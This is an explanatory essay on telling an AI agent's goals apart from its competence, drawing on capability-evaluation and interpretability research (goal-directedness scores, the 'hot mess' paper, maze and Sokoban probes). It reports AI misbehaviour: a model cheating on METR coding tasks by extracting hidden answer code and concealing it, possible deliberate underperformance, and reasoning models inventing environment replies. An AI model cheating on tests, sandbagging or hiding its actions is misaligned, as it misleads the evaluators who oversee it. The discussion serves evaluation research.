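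Much younger children seem to take skill into account when they judge character. In *Not So Innocent* (2015), Jara-Ettinger, Tenenbaum and Schulz showed toddlers two puppets that could both make a toy work, one easily and the other with difficulty. Both puppets then refused to help someone with the toy. The children judged the less competent puppet to be nicer, presumably because helping would have taken it more effort, so its refusal was weaker evidence of unwillingness.

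In both studies, the children learned about skill or preference separately from the choice they were judging. They also had to assume that agents weigh difficulty against reward sensibly and have noticed all their options. The results show that children reason this way, but not that real agents choose this way. A puppet that loves cookies and climbs well might still take the cracker because it didn't see the high shelf, or because it wanted to leave the cookie for somebody else.

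## Does giving the agent its goal let competence be measured on its own?

Experimenters can't tell a rat to want sugar, so they have to find out what it wants. A language model will usually attempt whatever task it is given, so a tester can choose the goal, write it into the instructions and score the result without having to infer the goal. If a model answers 90 of 100 addition problems correctly, it is 90% competent at those problems.

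Giving the agent a goal lets testers measure its competence at that *stated* goal. But testers often want to measure capability, meaning what the model would achieve if it tried, and stating a goal doesn't guarantee that the model adopts it. A model that gets only 10 of the addition problems right may be bad at addition, or it may have been trying to do something else. It may even have underperformed deliberately.

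### Success when trying

Some researchers define capability purely by how often a model succeeds. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats a task as practically impossible for a model that fails all 128 of its attempts, because its true success rate is then probably below 3/128, or about 2.3%. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) counts a question as within a model's range if the model's chance of answering correctly in one attempt exceeds a small threshold, typically between 0.1% and 1%. A model with a 1% chance per attempt has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of answering correctly at least once in 100 attempts.

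These definitions suit maths problems, which a model nearly always attempts. They are less suitable when a model refuses the task, because a model that refuses 128 times to write a phishing email would get the same score as a model that can't write one.

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose a conditional account instead. Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it tried. Philosophers have analysed human abilities along these lines since the early 20th century. Harding and Sharadin's example is Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries. Kevin may have the ability and still fail because the light is poor. He may also succeed without it if he is sorting the vases by condition and the forgeries happen to be the worn ones.

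The language model BERT was in Kevin's second position. It did well on tests of whether one statement follows from others, but largely by using simple rules, such as answering yes when the statements shared enough words. It did worse on examples that researchers wrote so that these rules would give the wrong answer. BERT could be described as reasoning badly or as matching words well.

If a model never succeeds without trying, its score is the product of two numbers:

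score = P(tries) × P(succeeds when it tries)

A score of 40% could come from a model that tries half the time and succeeds in 80% of those attempts, or from one that always tries and succeeds in 40%. Harding and Sharadin think that some common ways of improving scores affect how often the model tries, while others affect how often it succeeds when it tries. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt helps it to try the right task, and asking it to reason step by step makes its attempts more likely to succeed. That is plausible, but either change could raise a score from 40% to 80%, so the rise alone is not enough to tell them apart.

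### How to tell whether a model is trying

To separate the two factors, a tester has to know when the model is trying. Harding and Sharadin say that a model is trying to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at the task. They suggest testing whether the output changes when the tester changes something that matters to the task, and stays the same when the tester changes something that doesn't.

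Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model answers 57, which is correct. But if the user changes 23 to 24, the answer will still be 57, so the model wasn't trying to add. If the user instead asks for a random number between 50 and 60 and happens to get 57, the answer will probably change when the user rewords the question, so the model wasn't trying to add there either.

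A model can pass this test and still fail at the task, which should be possible if trying differs from succeeding. For example, a model's sums might always be one too high, so that it gives 58 for 23 + 34 and 59 for 24 + 34, however the question is worded. It may be trying to add and making a systematic mistake, in which case it can't add. Or it may be trying to find the sum plus one and succeeding, in which case it has never tried to add and nobody knows whether it can. Both explanations predict the same answer to every question.

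Harding and Sharadin acknowledge the general problem. They write that behavioural evidence will always underdetermine what a model's output is directed at, and that it may be necessary to look inside the model. They offer their test as one practical way of applying the account, which leads to this procedure:

1. Decide what counts as success and write many questions.
2. Put them to the model under several sets of conditions, such as different prompts.
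3. Throw away the outputs that don't come from trying, using a test chosen in advance.
4. Conclude that the model has the ability if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the questions that remain.

If a model refuses 90 questions out of 100 and gets 9 of the other 10 right, its overall score is 9%, but it succeeds in 90% of its attempts. Harding and Sharadin warn that the evidence is weaker when there are few attempts. The ten questions it attempted may also have been the easiest.

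The procedure gives a sensible account of models trained to avoid harmful answers. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly changes how often a model tries to write hate speech, for example, and leaves its ability to do so intact. As evidence, they point out that clever prompts can get round the training and a little further training can undo it. But if the training left nothing that could ever make the model try, they would want to say that the ability had gone. Even then, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. One amendment, taken from work on human abilities, requires that the model have some practically available action by which it would succeed.

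### Measuring how much of its ability a model uses

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to measure effort separately from ability. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of capability − random result)

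where each result is an average. Suppose a model has to build a tower from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random would give an average height of 14 cm, the model's towers average 16 cm, and they would average 17 cm if it made full use of its abilities. Its goal-directedness is (16 − 14) / (17 − 14) = 2/3.

A score of 1 means the model uses all its relevant abilities, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance. A negative score means it does worse than chance, and a score above 1 means the estimate of its abilities is wrong. A clumsy model can score 1 by fully using the abilities it has, which it couldn't do on a measure that depends only on results, such as maximum entropy goal-directedness. But the formula gives no score for AlphaGo if AlphaGo never beats AlphaZero, because full use of its ability would then win as many games as random play, and the denominator would be zero.

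The difficult number is the result with full use of capability, since nobody can observe it directly. Everitt and colleagues estimate it by dividing each task into smaller ones and testing the model on those separately. They used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high, with three, four or five blocks in each run:

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the highest tower of two | Estimating a block's height |
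| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as high as possible | Listing, evaluating and choosing arrangements |
| Plan and execute | Do the same, and also build the towers | The same, plus building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights | All of these |

A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading contained a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. Averaging several readings reduced this error. For a 10 cm block, the standard deviation was 1 cm for one reading and 0.5 cm for the average of four. In the two tasks that involved building a plan, there was also a 20% chance that an action would go wrong and a 20% chance that a Wikipedia passage would appear as a distraction.

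To estimate what a model could achieve in the first task, the researchers took the real heights of the blocks and added errors the model had made when its only task was to estimate a height. If the real heights were 9, 8 and 7.5 cm and the errors were −0.2, −0.4 and +0.3 cm, the model's estimates would be 8.8, 7.6 and 7.8 cm. It would choose the first and third blocks and build a tower of 16.5 cm, although 17 cm was possible. The average over 10,000 such simulations is the result expected if the model fully used its capability.

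The researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025:

- Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash
- OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o
- Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet

They ran each model 30 times on every task and subtask for each number of blocks. They also tried models trained to reason at length before answering, but these often made up the environment's replies, which made systematic testing difficult.

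Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took significantly fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several readings, and then built a poor tower without taking them.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about a model. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar when the researchers knocked down a half-built tower to see whether the model would rebuild it.

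Encouragement had only a modest effect. The researchers added a line to Gemini 2.0 Flash's general instructions telling it to "really go for it", or one suggesting that its answer didn't matter. The first improved its results in the information-gathering task and the second made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model remained well short of its estimated capability, so if low motivation was the cause, encouragement did little to correct it.

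All eight models are now well out of date, so their ranking is weak evidence about how current models would rank. The formula can be applied to any model, but how informative the result is depends on the estimate of capability.

### Do small tasks reveal full ability?

Everitt and colleagues assume that a small task demands less motivation than a large one. If a model also makes less than its full effort on the small tasks, they will underestimate its ability. Suppose the model in the example could build a 17 cm tower with full effort, but it estimates heights so carelessly that the researchers predict only 16 cm. Since it builds a 16 cm tower, its score rises from 2/3 to (16 − 14) / (16 − 14) = 1, and it appears fully motivated but less able than it is.

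The height-estimation task may not measure competence on its own. The researchers use a model's errors in the task to estimate its ability, but they also use the number of readings it takes as a separate measure of goal-directedness. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Flash took three readings, averaged them and submitted 9.26 cm for a block of 9.46 cm. It could have taken more readings without penalty, so its error reflects both its ability to estimate and its willingness to keep measuring.

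The researchers argue that their results support the assumption. If it were false, they say, either the models would appear fully goal-directed or the length of the conversation would explain why they did worse on the larger tasks. They tested the second possibility by giving the Gemini models the small tasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally still did better than on the undivided task, although Gemini 1.5 Flash sometimes did not.

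This is good evidence that models leave some ability unused in the larger tasks, but it doesn't show that they use all of it in the smaller ones. A score well below 1 is therefore more informative than a score near 1, which could come from a model that leaves the same share of its ability unused in both.

A low score might also come from bad planning, if the model can do every part of a task but can't work out how to combine them. Everitt and colleagues read the records of the runs and found that the models nearly always had the right idea. But in three of the four tasks, the researchers had to add a hint that the first arrangement a model finds may not be the best.

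*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) describes a similar gap without mentioning effort. It tests models that work with several kinds of data, such as text and images, and measures how well they perform a step on their own, with correct answers to the earlier steps, and with false ones. Suppose a model succeeds at the last step 50% of the time on its own and 80% of the time when given the correct earlier answers. The paper treats both figures as measures of capability, and the difference as the influence of the earlier steps. But the model may get those steps wrong because it can't do them or because it rushes through them, and supplying the answers helps in either case.

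Everitt and colleagues also acknowledge that they measure directedness only towards the goal in the prompt. A model's training may have taught it to keep its answers short and finish promptly. Suppose a model would give up 0.1 cm of height to avoid each extra reading. Four more readings of each of four blocks might raise its tower from 16 to 17 cm, but the model would give up 1.6 cm to avoid those 16 readings. It therefore pursues its own goal perfectly by stopping, although its goal-directedness towards the tester's goal is still 2/3.

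### When a model cheats on the test

A low score is easier to interpret when a model openly does something other than the task. METR ran into this in June 2026, when it tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies to get a better result. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up.

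Each of METR's three rules for scoring those runs assumes something different about the goal:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | The goal is to solve the task within the rules, and cheating counts as not being able to |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | The goal is the same, but a run with cheating is no evidence either way |
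| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | The goal is to pass the test by any means, or the model could have passed honestly |

METR normally uses the first rule. It is reasonable for someone who wants to know how often the model will deliver honest work, because a model that could do the work but cheats instead is no more useful to them than one that can't. But it probably underestimates the model's capability, since the model may have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on.

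The second rule is closest to Harding and Sharadin's procedure, which also discards runs where the model wasn't trying to do the task. Whether this is fair depends on why the model cheats. Suppose that in ten long tasks it solves two honestly, fails two honestly and cheats in six. Counting the six as failures gives a success rate of 2/10, or 20%. Discarding them gives 2/4, or 50%, and counting them as successes gives 8/10, or 80%. If the model cheats only on tasks it can't solve honestly, 20% is the right measure of its capability. If it cheats because that is quicker, and could have solved all six honestly, the right measure is 80%. The 50% figure is right only if it could have solved three of the six.

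Discarding runs also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain. Even the estimate that counts cheating as failure has an interval from 5 to 40 hours.

None of the three figures was robust, so METR judged the model's capability from its scores on other tests, which OpenAI had shared, and from the long-term trend in AI progress. METR concluded that the model was probably not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. This makes the highest estimate less credible, as long as the other scores don't have the same problem.

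The word "cheating" implies a judgement about what the model understood. A model that takes a coding task for a puzzle in which any method is allowed may think it is following the rules. METR believes the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often models cheat, which partly fits this explanation. But METR also reports that the model concealed misbehaviour, and a model that thought it was doing nothing wrong would have less reason to hide what it did.

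### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Some researchers look at how a model's errors vary instead of asking whether it is trying. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* describes Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's suggestion that an agent's effective capability on an objective is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. This again leaves two unknowns, the total capability and the fraction.

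*The Hot Mess of AI*, which Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, puts its division of error into bias and variance as a formula:

error = bias² + variance

The researchers asked a model each question at least 30 times. Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the target, and variance measures how much its answers differ from that average. The researchers call variance's share of the total error *error-incoherence*, which is 0 if a model gives the same wrong answer every time.

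Suppose instead that a model gives the right answer in 90% of runs and the same wrong answer in the other 10%. Under the Brier score, one of the paper's measures of error, a right answer counts as 0 and a wrong one as 2, so the average error is 0.2. The average answer puts 0.9 on the right option and 0.1 on the wrong one, so bias² is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The remaining 0.18 is variance, and error-incoherence is 0.18 / 0.2 = 90%.

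The model in this example makes only one kind of mistake, but its error counts as mostly incoherent because it makes the mistake rarely. The mistake may occur because the model sometimes forgets a fact or sometimes pursues a different goal. A high share of variance in the error therefore doesn't rule out a wrong goal.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. In all of these, errors became more inconsistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models usually reason for longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were considerably more inconsistent but about equally accurate.

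Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but their errors tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced variance and left bias unchanged, as theory predicts.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) say in their summary that incoherence, rather than systematic misalignment, increasingly dominates failures as tasks get harder and reasoning gets longer. The online post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that larger models were more coherent in most settings. It adds that, by the paper's measure, a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as extremely coherent, and that a model can have a high share of variance and hardly any error. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding about longer reasoning but argues that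 "incoherence" covers several kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the main experiment, which groups questions by how long the models reasoned, doesn't establish the paper's conclusion. The comparison between runs of the same question partly answers this objection. But it doesn't show that longer reasoning *causes* inconsistency, because a run may be longer when the model's reasoning has already become confused.

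The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* called the measure simply "incoherence". The later name is better because the measure describes a pattern of errors, which doesn't have to reflect how coherently the model pursues a goal.

### A consistent error can be a fixed limitation

The paper describes bias as the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, but researchers can measure bias using only a target they choose. Someone who always says that Sydney is the capital of Australia is consistently wrong. They may be trying to answer correctly but hold a false belief, or they may be trying to mislead. Asking them another 30 times wouldn't show which explanation is right.

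*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) interprets consistent failure differently. In its invented example, a model attempts each of ten tasks four times. If the model comes to solve six tasks on every attempt and never solves the other four, the paper says it has lost *capability*. If it solves nine tasks at least once but none on all four attempts, it has lost *reliability*. This paper therefore associates consistent failure with a lack of ability, while the other associates it with a wrong goal. A table of successes and failures is compatible with both interpretations.

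An experiment in *The Hot Mess of AI* shows how inability can produce consistency. The researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models reduced bias faster than variance. The researchers take this to mean that the models learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it over many steps. After a certain point, the smaller models could no longer follow the correct path and got stuck, which reduced their variance even though, as far as anyone knows, they hadn't acquired a new goal of stopping there.

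The paper also divides bias into the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what its designers intended. This distinguishes failing to learn an objective from choosing a bad one. But wrong goals and fixed limitations both still contribute to the first gap.

A tester who infers capability from a score on an assigned task has to assume that the model understood the goal, adopted it and made a full effort. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block only once. Its goal may have been to build the highest tower it could, and it misjudged how much another measurement would help. Or its goal may have been to finish quickly. Its remark that it should probably take more measurements favours the second explanation, if what a model writes is a reliable guide to why it acts.

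## Does looking inside the agent break the circle?

Suppose an observer could look inside the agent at the two doors and find one part that registers where the coin is and another that steers the agent towards it. This would be evidence about the agent's goal that doesn't depend on how often it gets the coin. A clumsy agent could have the same parts as a skilled one, and an agent that reached coins only by accident might have neither.

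Looking inside a neural network means examining its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, and its *activations*, the numbers it computes from those weights for each input. Researchers can read activations by training a *probe*, a small classifier that tries to predict some fact, such as the coin's position, from the activations alone. They can also change activations while the network is running and observe how the network behaves.

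A successful probe shows that the network's activations contain information about the coin's location, but the network may not use it. An experimenter can test this by changing the activations to those for "coin on the left" while the coin is on the right. An agent that uses the information should then go left.

### Moving the cheese inside the network

Besides their CoinRun agents, Langosco and colleagues trained networks to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. One of these networks trained only on mazes with the cheese somewhere in the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner.

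Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner separate at some point. Always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time, while a statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after allowing for the length of the walk. They conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on the context. But it might instead have a single goal, cheese, and respond to it more reliably at close range.

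The network has 128 *channels* about halfway through, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the maze. The researchers found by eye that 11 of these channels track the cheese. To check, they replaced the activations in those channels with ones from another maze. This changed the network's preferred move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

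The researchers then raised a single activation out of 32,768. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. But they couldn't send it everywhere, and it was harder to send to places far from its usual route to the corner. In small mazes, the network gave each move on the direct path to the target an average probability of about 0.65 when they edited one channel and 0.70 when they edited all 11. If every move had a probability of 0.70, the mouse would have less than a 3% chance of walking ten squares without a wrong move. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

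Mini and colleagues call these channels representations of a goal, but the channels could equally be beliefs about where the cheese is. Editing them is an internal version of moving the coin to the other door, and it has the same limitation, because a mouse that wanted to avoid cheese but mostly failed would also follow the edit.

Another experiment came closer to changing what the mouse wants. The researchers subtracted a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. The mouse became much less likely to go for the cheese, as if it had lost its appetite. But the subtraction often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and adding the vector didn't make the mouse more likely to go for it. Adding a similar vector for the corner did attract the mouse there, but subtracting it didn't put the mouse off.

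Looking inside the maze network did help with a question that stayed open in CoinRun, whether the agent failed to recognise a moved coin. The maze network registers cheese in many places, and it can ignore the cheese even when researchers transplant activations that mark the cheese's position. So a failure to detect the cheese is unlikely to fully explain why the agent ignores it, although later parts of the network may fail to use that information.

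### Changing a plan without changing the goal

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one bad push may make a level unsolvable. Several researchers have studied a type of network that processes each position several times before it moves. Nobody built a planning procedure into it, but it plays as if it plans ahead.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before acting.

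They then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added activations that marked the short route as unused and the start of the long route as part of the plan. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size in random directions.

| Layer edited | Agent takes the long route | Same, random edit | Agent pushes a box the long way | Same, random edit |
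|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, and their success rates varied widely, but the targeted edits worked much better. This is good evidence that the agent uses the plan that the probes read. But in every successful run, the boxes still ended up on the targets, so the edits changed how the agent reached its apparent goal but not the goal itself.

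Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, made similar edits in ordinary difficult levels. When they edited the direction in which the agent planned to push a box, the agent followed the edit in 49.3% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted any that worked without obviously trapping the box. They also edited which target the agent would fill next, which is closer to a goal than the direction of a push. The agent followed those edits in only 4.6% of cases, or 13.2% under the more generous rule. The probe for the next target was less accurate, so the edits may have missed whatever the agent uses.

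When the researchers stopped editing, the agent usually made a better plan and followed it. This looks like the correction after a disturbance that Nagel took as a sign of a goal. The researchers suggest a simpler explanation for some of this resistance. They edited one square at a time, so activations for the other squares still conflicted with the new plan. They also searched the network for a number representing how good each plan is, which would be the nearest thing to a reward function, but didn't find one.

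In a later study of the same kind of network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) did not need a probe to find the plan. They identified individual channels that hold it, with separate channels for separate directions. Editing the channels for box movements redirected the agent in 86.3% of cases, and editing the channels for its own movements did so in 53.2%. Editing channels that hold only the next move was the most reliable, at 99.7%. But changing the next move is almost like moving the agent by hand, so this result reveals very little about what the agent wants.

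The same study also found a way to change the agent's skill. The network plans by extending short pieces of route forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When the researchers multiplied the weights that do this by 1.4, the agent solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. It apparently became more competent at the same goal. But the evidence that the goal stayed the same is, again, the agent's success in pushing the boxes onto the targets.

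### A language model crosses a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used behavioural tests and probes to study GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI. In a prompt, they showed the model a whole grid made of text symbols and told it to reach the square marked G in as few steps as possible. The model chose one move at a time.

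The grids were between 7 and 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to mazes. The model chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Its performance didn't change significantly when the researchers rotated or reflected the grids, swapped their rows and columns, or exchanged the start and the goal. This is evidence against the model relying on a simple habit, such as always heading up and to the right. But if the original grids already had goals in every direction, such a habit would help on some and hurt on others, and it might not show up in the average.

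In another test, the model had to fetch a key to open a door, and it succeeded in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. In a third grid, two routes were equally short, but one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67.3% of runs.

Arghal and colleagues suspect a conflict between the goal in the prompt and associations from training, such as the link between keys and progress in games. The model may have a mild desire for keys or a habit of collecting them. It may also have believed it needed this one, because the instructions for these grids explained that keys open doors and that the model must pick up the key first.

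Next, the researchers recorded the model's activations just before and just after it reasoned in writing, and trained a probe to predict from them what was in each square of the grid. The probe labelled up to about 76% of the squares correctly. It located walls only roughly, but on average it placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions, even on the largest grids.

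The map became harder to read after the model had reasoned, but the model's next move became easier to predict. A different probe predicted that move correctly 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% after, compared with 25% for a random guess. The reasoning may have turned information about the grid into a decision.

### Did the model act sensibly on a wrong map?

Arghal and colleagues treat the decoded maps as the model's beliefs. If a move is wrong on the real grid but right on the map, the error comes from the model's picture of the grid rather than its pursuit of the goal. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. The figure ranged from 37.4% in the most maze-like grids to 88.4% in grids with few walls. The researchers conclude that many of the model's failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid.

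However, even a map unrelated to what the model believes would make some errors look optimal by chance. If one of the four possible moves is optimal on that map, about 25% of errors will be optimal on it, and if two are, about 50% will. Two moves are often optimal on an open floor, for example when the goal is above and to the right. The average of 57.9% is therefore less impressive than it sounds, and 37.4% may be close to what chance would produce.

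This calculation is crude because the decoded maps are roughly accurate, and a perfectly accurate map would explain none of the agent's errors. A proper baseline, which Arghal and colleagues don't report, would use maps with mistakes of the same size in random directions.

They do report the reverse figure, the share of moves that were suboptimal on the map but optimal on the real grid. On the smallest grids, 2.7 of every 100 moves were suboptimal on the real grid, and about 1.3 of those were optimal on the map. But 9.9 of every 100 moves were suboptimal on the map, and about 8.6 of those were optimal on the real grid. On the largest grids, about 12.8 moves per 100 were suboptimal only on the real grid, and about 13.1 were suboptimal only on the map.

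If the maps showed what the model believed, and the model acted sensibly on its beliefs, its moves should fit the maps better than the real grids. They fit the maps worse, averaging 82.5% against 86.9% for the real grids. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to their method, which reduces a blurred position to one square. When they allowed for several possible positions, the model's moves fitted the maps better than the real grids. But if a move counts as optimal whenever it suits any of the possible positions, allowing more positions will make more moves count as optimal, whatever the model believes.

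Changing the activations could have shown whether the model uses the map. The researchers took pairs of small grids that differed in the position of either the model or the goal and that called for different moves. While the model worked on one grid, they inserted activations from the other. When they did this in a single layer, the model's move changed in none of 456 attempts. It did change when they replaced the activations in all layers at once. (The main text says that this worked only at certain places in the text, including the description of the grid, while an appendix says that it always worked.)

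The failed attempts don't rule out that the model has a map, because the information may be spread over many layers. But replacing every layer's activations for the description of a grid is very close to showing the model a different grid, so that test adds little to what the researchers could have learned by moving the G.

The goal came from the prompt. The "goal" probe finds the square marked G, and the model would need that location whether it was told to reach the square or avoid it. The experiment therefore shows that the model has information about the place it was told to reach. It doesn't identify anything inside the model that gives it the goal of going there, and it wasn't designed to discover a goal that nobody had assigned.

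### A detector for goals in general

A more ambitious approach is to train a classifier to recognise goal-directed systems from their internals, whatever their goals. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) calls a policy goal-directed if it is well described as nearly optimal for many *sparse* reward functions, which give rewards in only a few situations. An agent that seldom receives rewards has to look further ahead to get them.

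To measure this, they compare two ways of producing policies, such as choosing one at random and finding one that does well on a sparse reward. A classifier estimates how likely it is that each method produced a given policy. If both methods are equally common and the classifier gives the sparse-reward method an 80% probability, the policy's goal-directedness is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

Xu and Rivera first tried this in small artificial environments. They then trained Llama-2-7B, Meta's language model, further on maths problems. In "dense" training, the model learned from every *token* (a word or part of a word) in each text. In sparse training, it learned from only one or ten random tokens. A classifier trained to distinguish the activations of dense and sparse versions also put models trained on a different set of maths problems in the right order. Its accuracy was above 70% for the dense version.

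This shows that the density of training leaves a detectable trace, but the trace may be unrelated to goals. All the versions learned to reproduce solutions to maths problems, so if they acquired a goal, it was presumably the same one. Learning from fewer tokens is also only loosely similar to receiving fewer rewards, and Xu and Rivera present the results as preliminary. They acknowledge that their definition relies on the intentional stance. The classifier's standard for "goal-directed" comes from labelled examples, and somebody has to choose the labels before looking inside.

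Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any such detector can work. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved sorting points into two groups, but the groups differed between tasks. They trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its raw weights. The classifiers did no better than chance, which Rajcic and Søgaard take as a sign that networks don't encode goals directly.

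The experiment provides little evidence about probes that read activations. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input first by *a* and then by *b*. One task requires the product *ab* to be 6 and the other requires it to be −6. The weights (2, 3) and (−2, −3) solve the first task, and (2, −3) and (−2, 3) solve the second. No straight line in the plane of *a* and *b* separates the first pair from the second, so a linear classifier that reads the weights can't tell which task the network solves. But if the input is 1, the output is 6 for the first task and −6 for the second, so a probe can tell the tasks apart by reading that one activation.

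A network's weights determine everything it does, so if two networks sort points differently, the difference must be somewhere in their weights. The classifiers may have failed to find it, a possibility Rajcic and Søgaard mention. It's also a stretch to call sorting points a goal, since the networks don't choose actions to achieve an outcome.

Rajcic and Søgaard's conceptual objections are stronger. One is *multiple realizability*, the idea that different systems can have the same goal but work in completely different ways. This is a serious problem for a universal detector. It matters less when researchers study one network at a time, as in the maze and Sokoban work, because they can train a new probe for each network. But a single network may pursue a goal in several ways at once. The maze network had 11 channels that tracked the cheese, and others that the researchers didn't find, so failing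 to find a goal in one place doesn't show that the network lacks it.

Another objection is that an agent's goal may depend partly on its environment. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to look for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. If cheese is the only yellow thing in its world, we would say it is looking for cheese. If the same mouse were in a world of yellow soap, we might describe its goal differently, although nothing inside it would have changed.

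The agent may also contain no representation of its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study of mice whose brain cells tracked how far the animals had got through a task. The mice could use this tracking to reach several different goals without representing each one explicitly.

### Goal, belief or habit

Suppose the observer at the two doors finds an activation that is high whenever the agent is about to go right. It could be part of a belief about where the coin is, a desire for the coin or a habit of turning right. These are the results to expect if the coin is on the right and the observer then either moves it or switches the activation off:

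| What the activation represents | Move the coin to the left | Switch the activation off |
|---|---|---|
| A belief that the coin is on the right | The activation falls | The agent no longer favours the right-hand door |
| A desire for the coin | The activation stays high | The agent loses interest in the coin, wherever it is |
| A habit of turning right | The activation stays high | The agent stops favouring the right, wherever the coin is |

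The observer can identify the belief by reading the activation, as long as the agent notices that the coin has moved. To tell desire from habit, the observer has to see what the agent does after the edit and interpret that behaviour. Even then, an edit that seems to remove a desire may instead have stopped the agent from perceiving the coin, just as subtracting the cheese vector often stopped the agent from perceiving the cheese.

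Inspection doesn't remove the double negation either. Suppose the observer finds that the agent assigns −1 to the coin and 0 to the empty room, and usually chooses the door with the lower number. An engineer would call the numbers costs and conclude that the agent wants the coin, but they could also be values, in which case the agent dislikes the coin and has a faulty procedure that picks the worse option. Even after seeing every number and every step, the observer still has to assume that the agent mostly chooses what it prefers.

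However, looking inside the agent can rule out some explanations that observing its behaviour can't. If the Sokoban agent worked like Armstrong and Mindermann's indifferent planner, it wouldn't need to build routes backwards from the targets or revise them when they hit a wall. Evidence that it does both makes the absurd explanations much less plausible, and that evidence would still be available if the agent failed the level.

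An observer who calls a state inside an agent its goal has to assume that the state plays the same role in untested situations, and that editing it doesn't also change what the agent perceives or can do. The experiments on the maze network are consistent with at least two accounts. The network's goal may be cheese, which it responds to weakly from a distance, or its goal may be to reach the corner, with cheese easily distracting it on the way.
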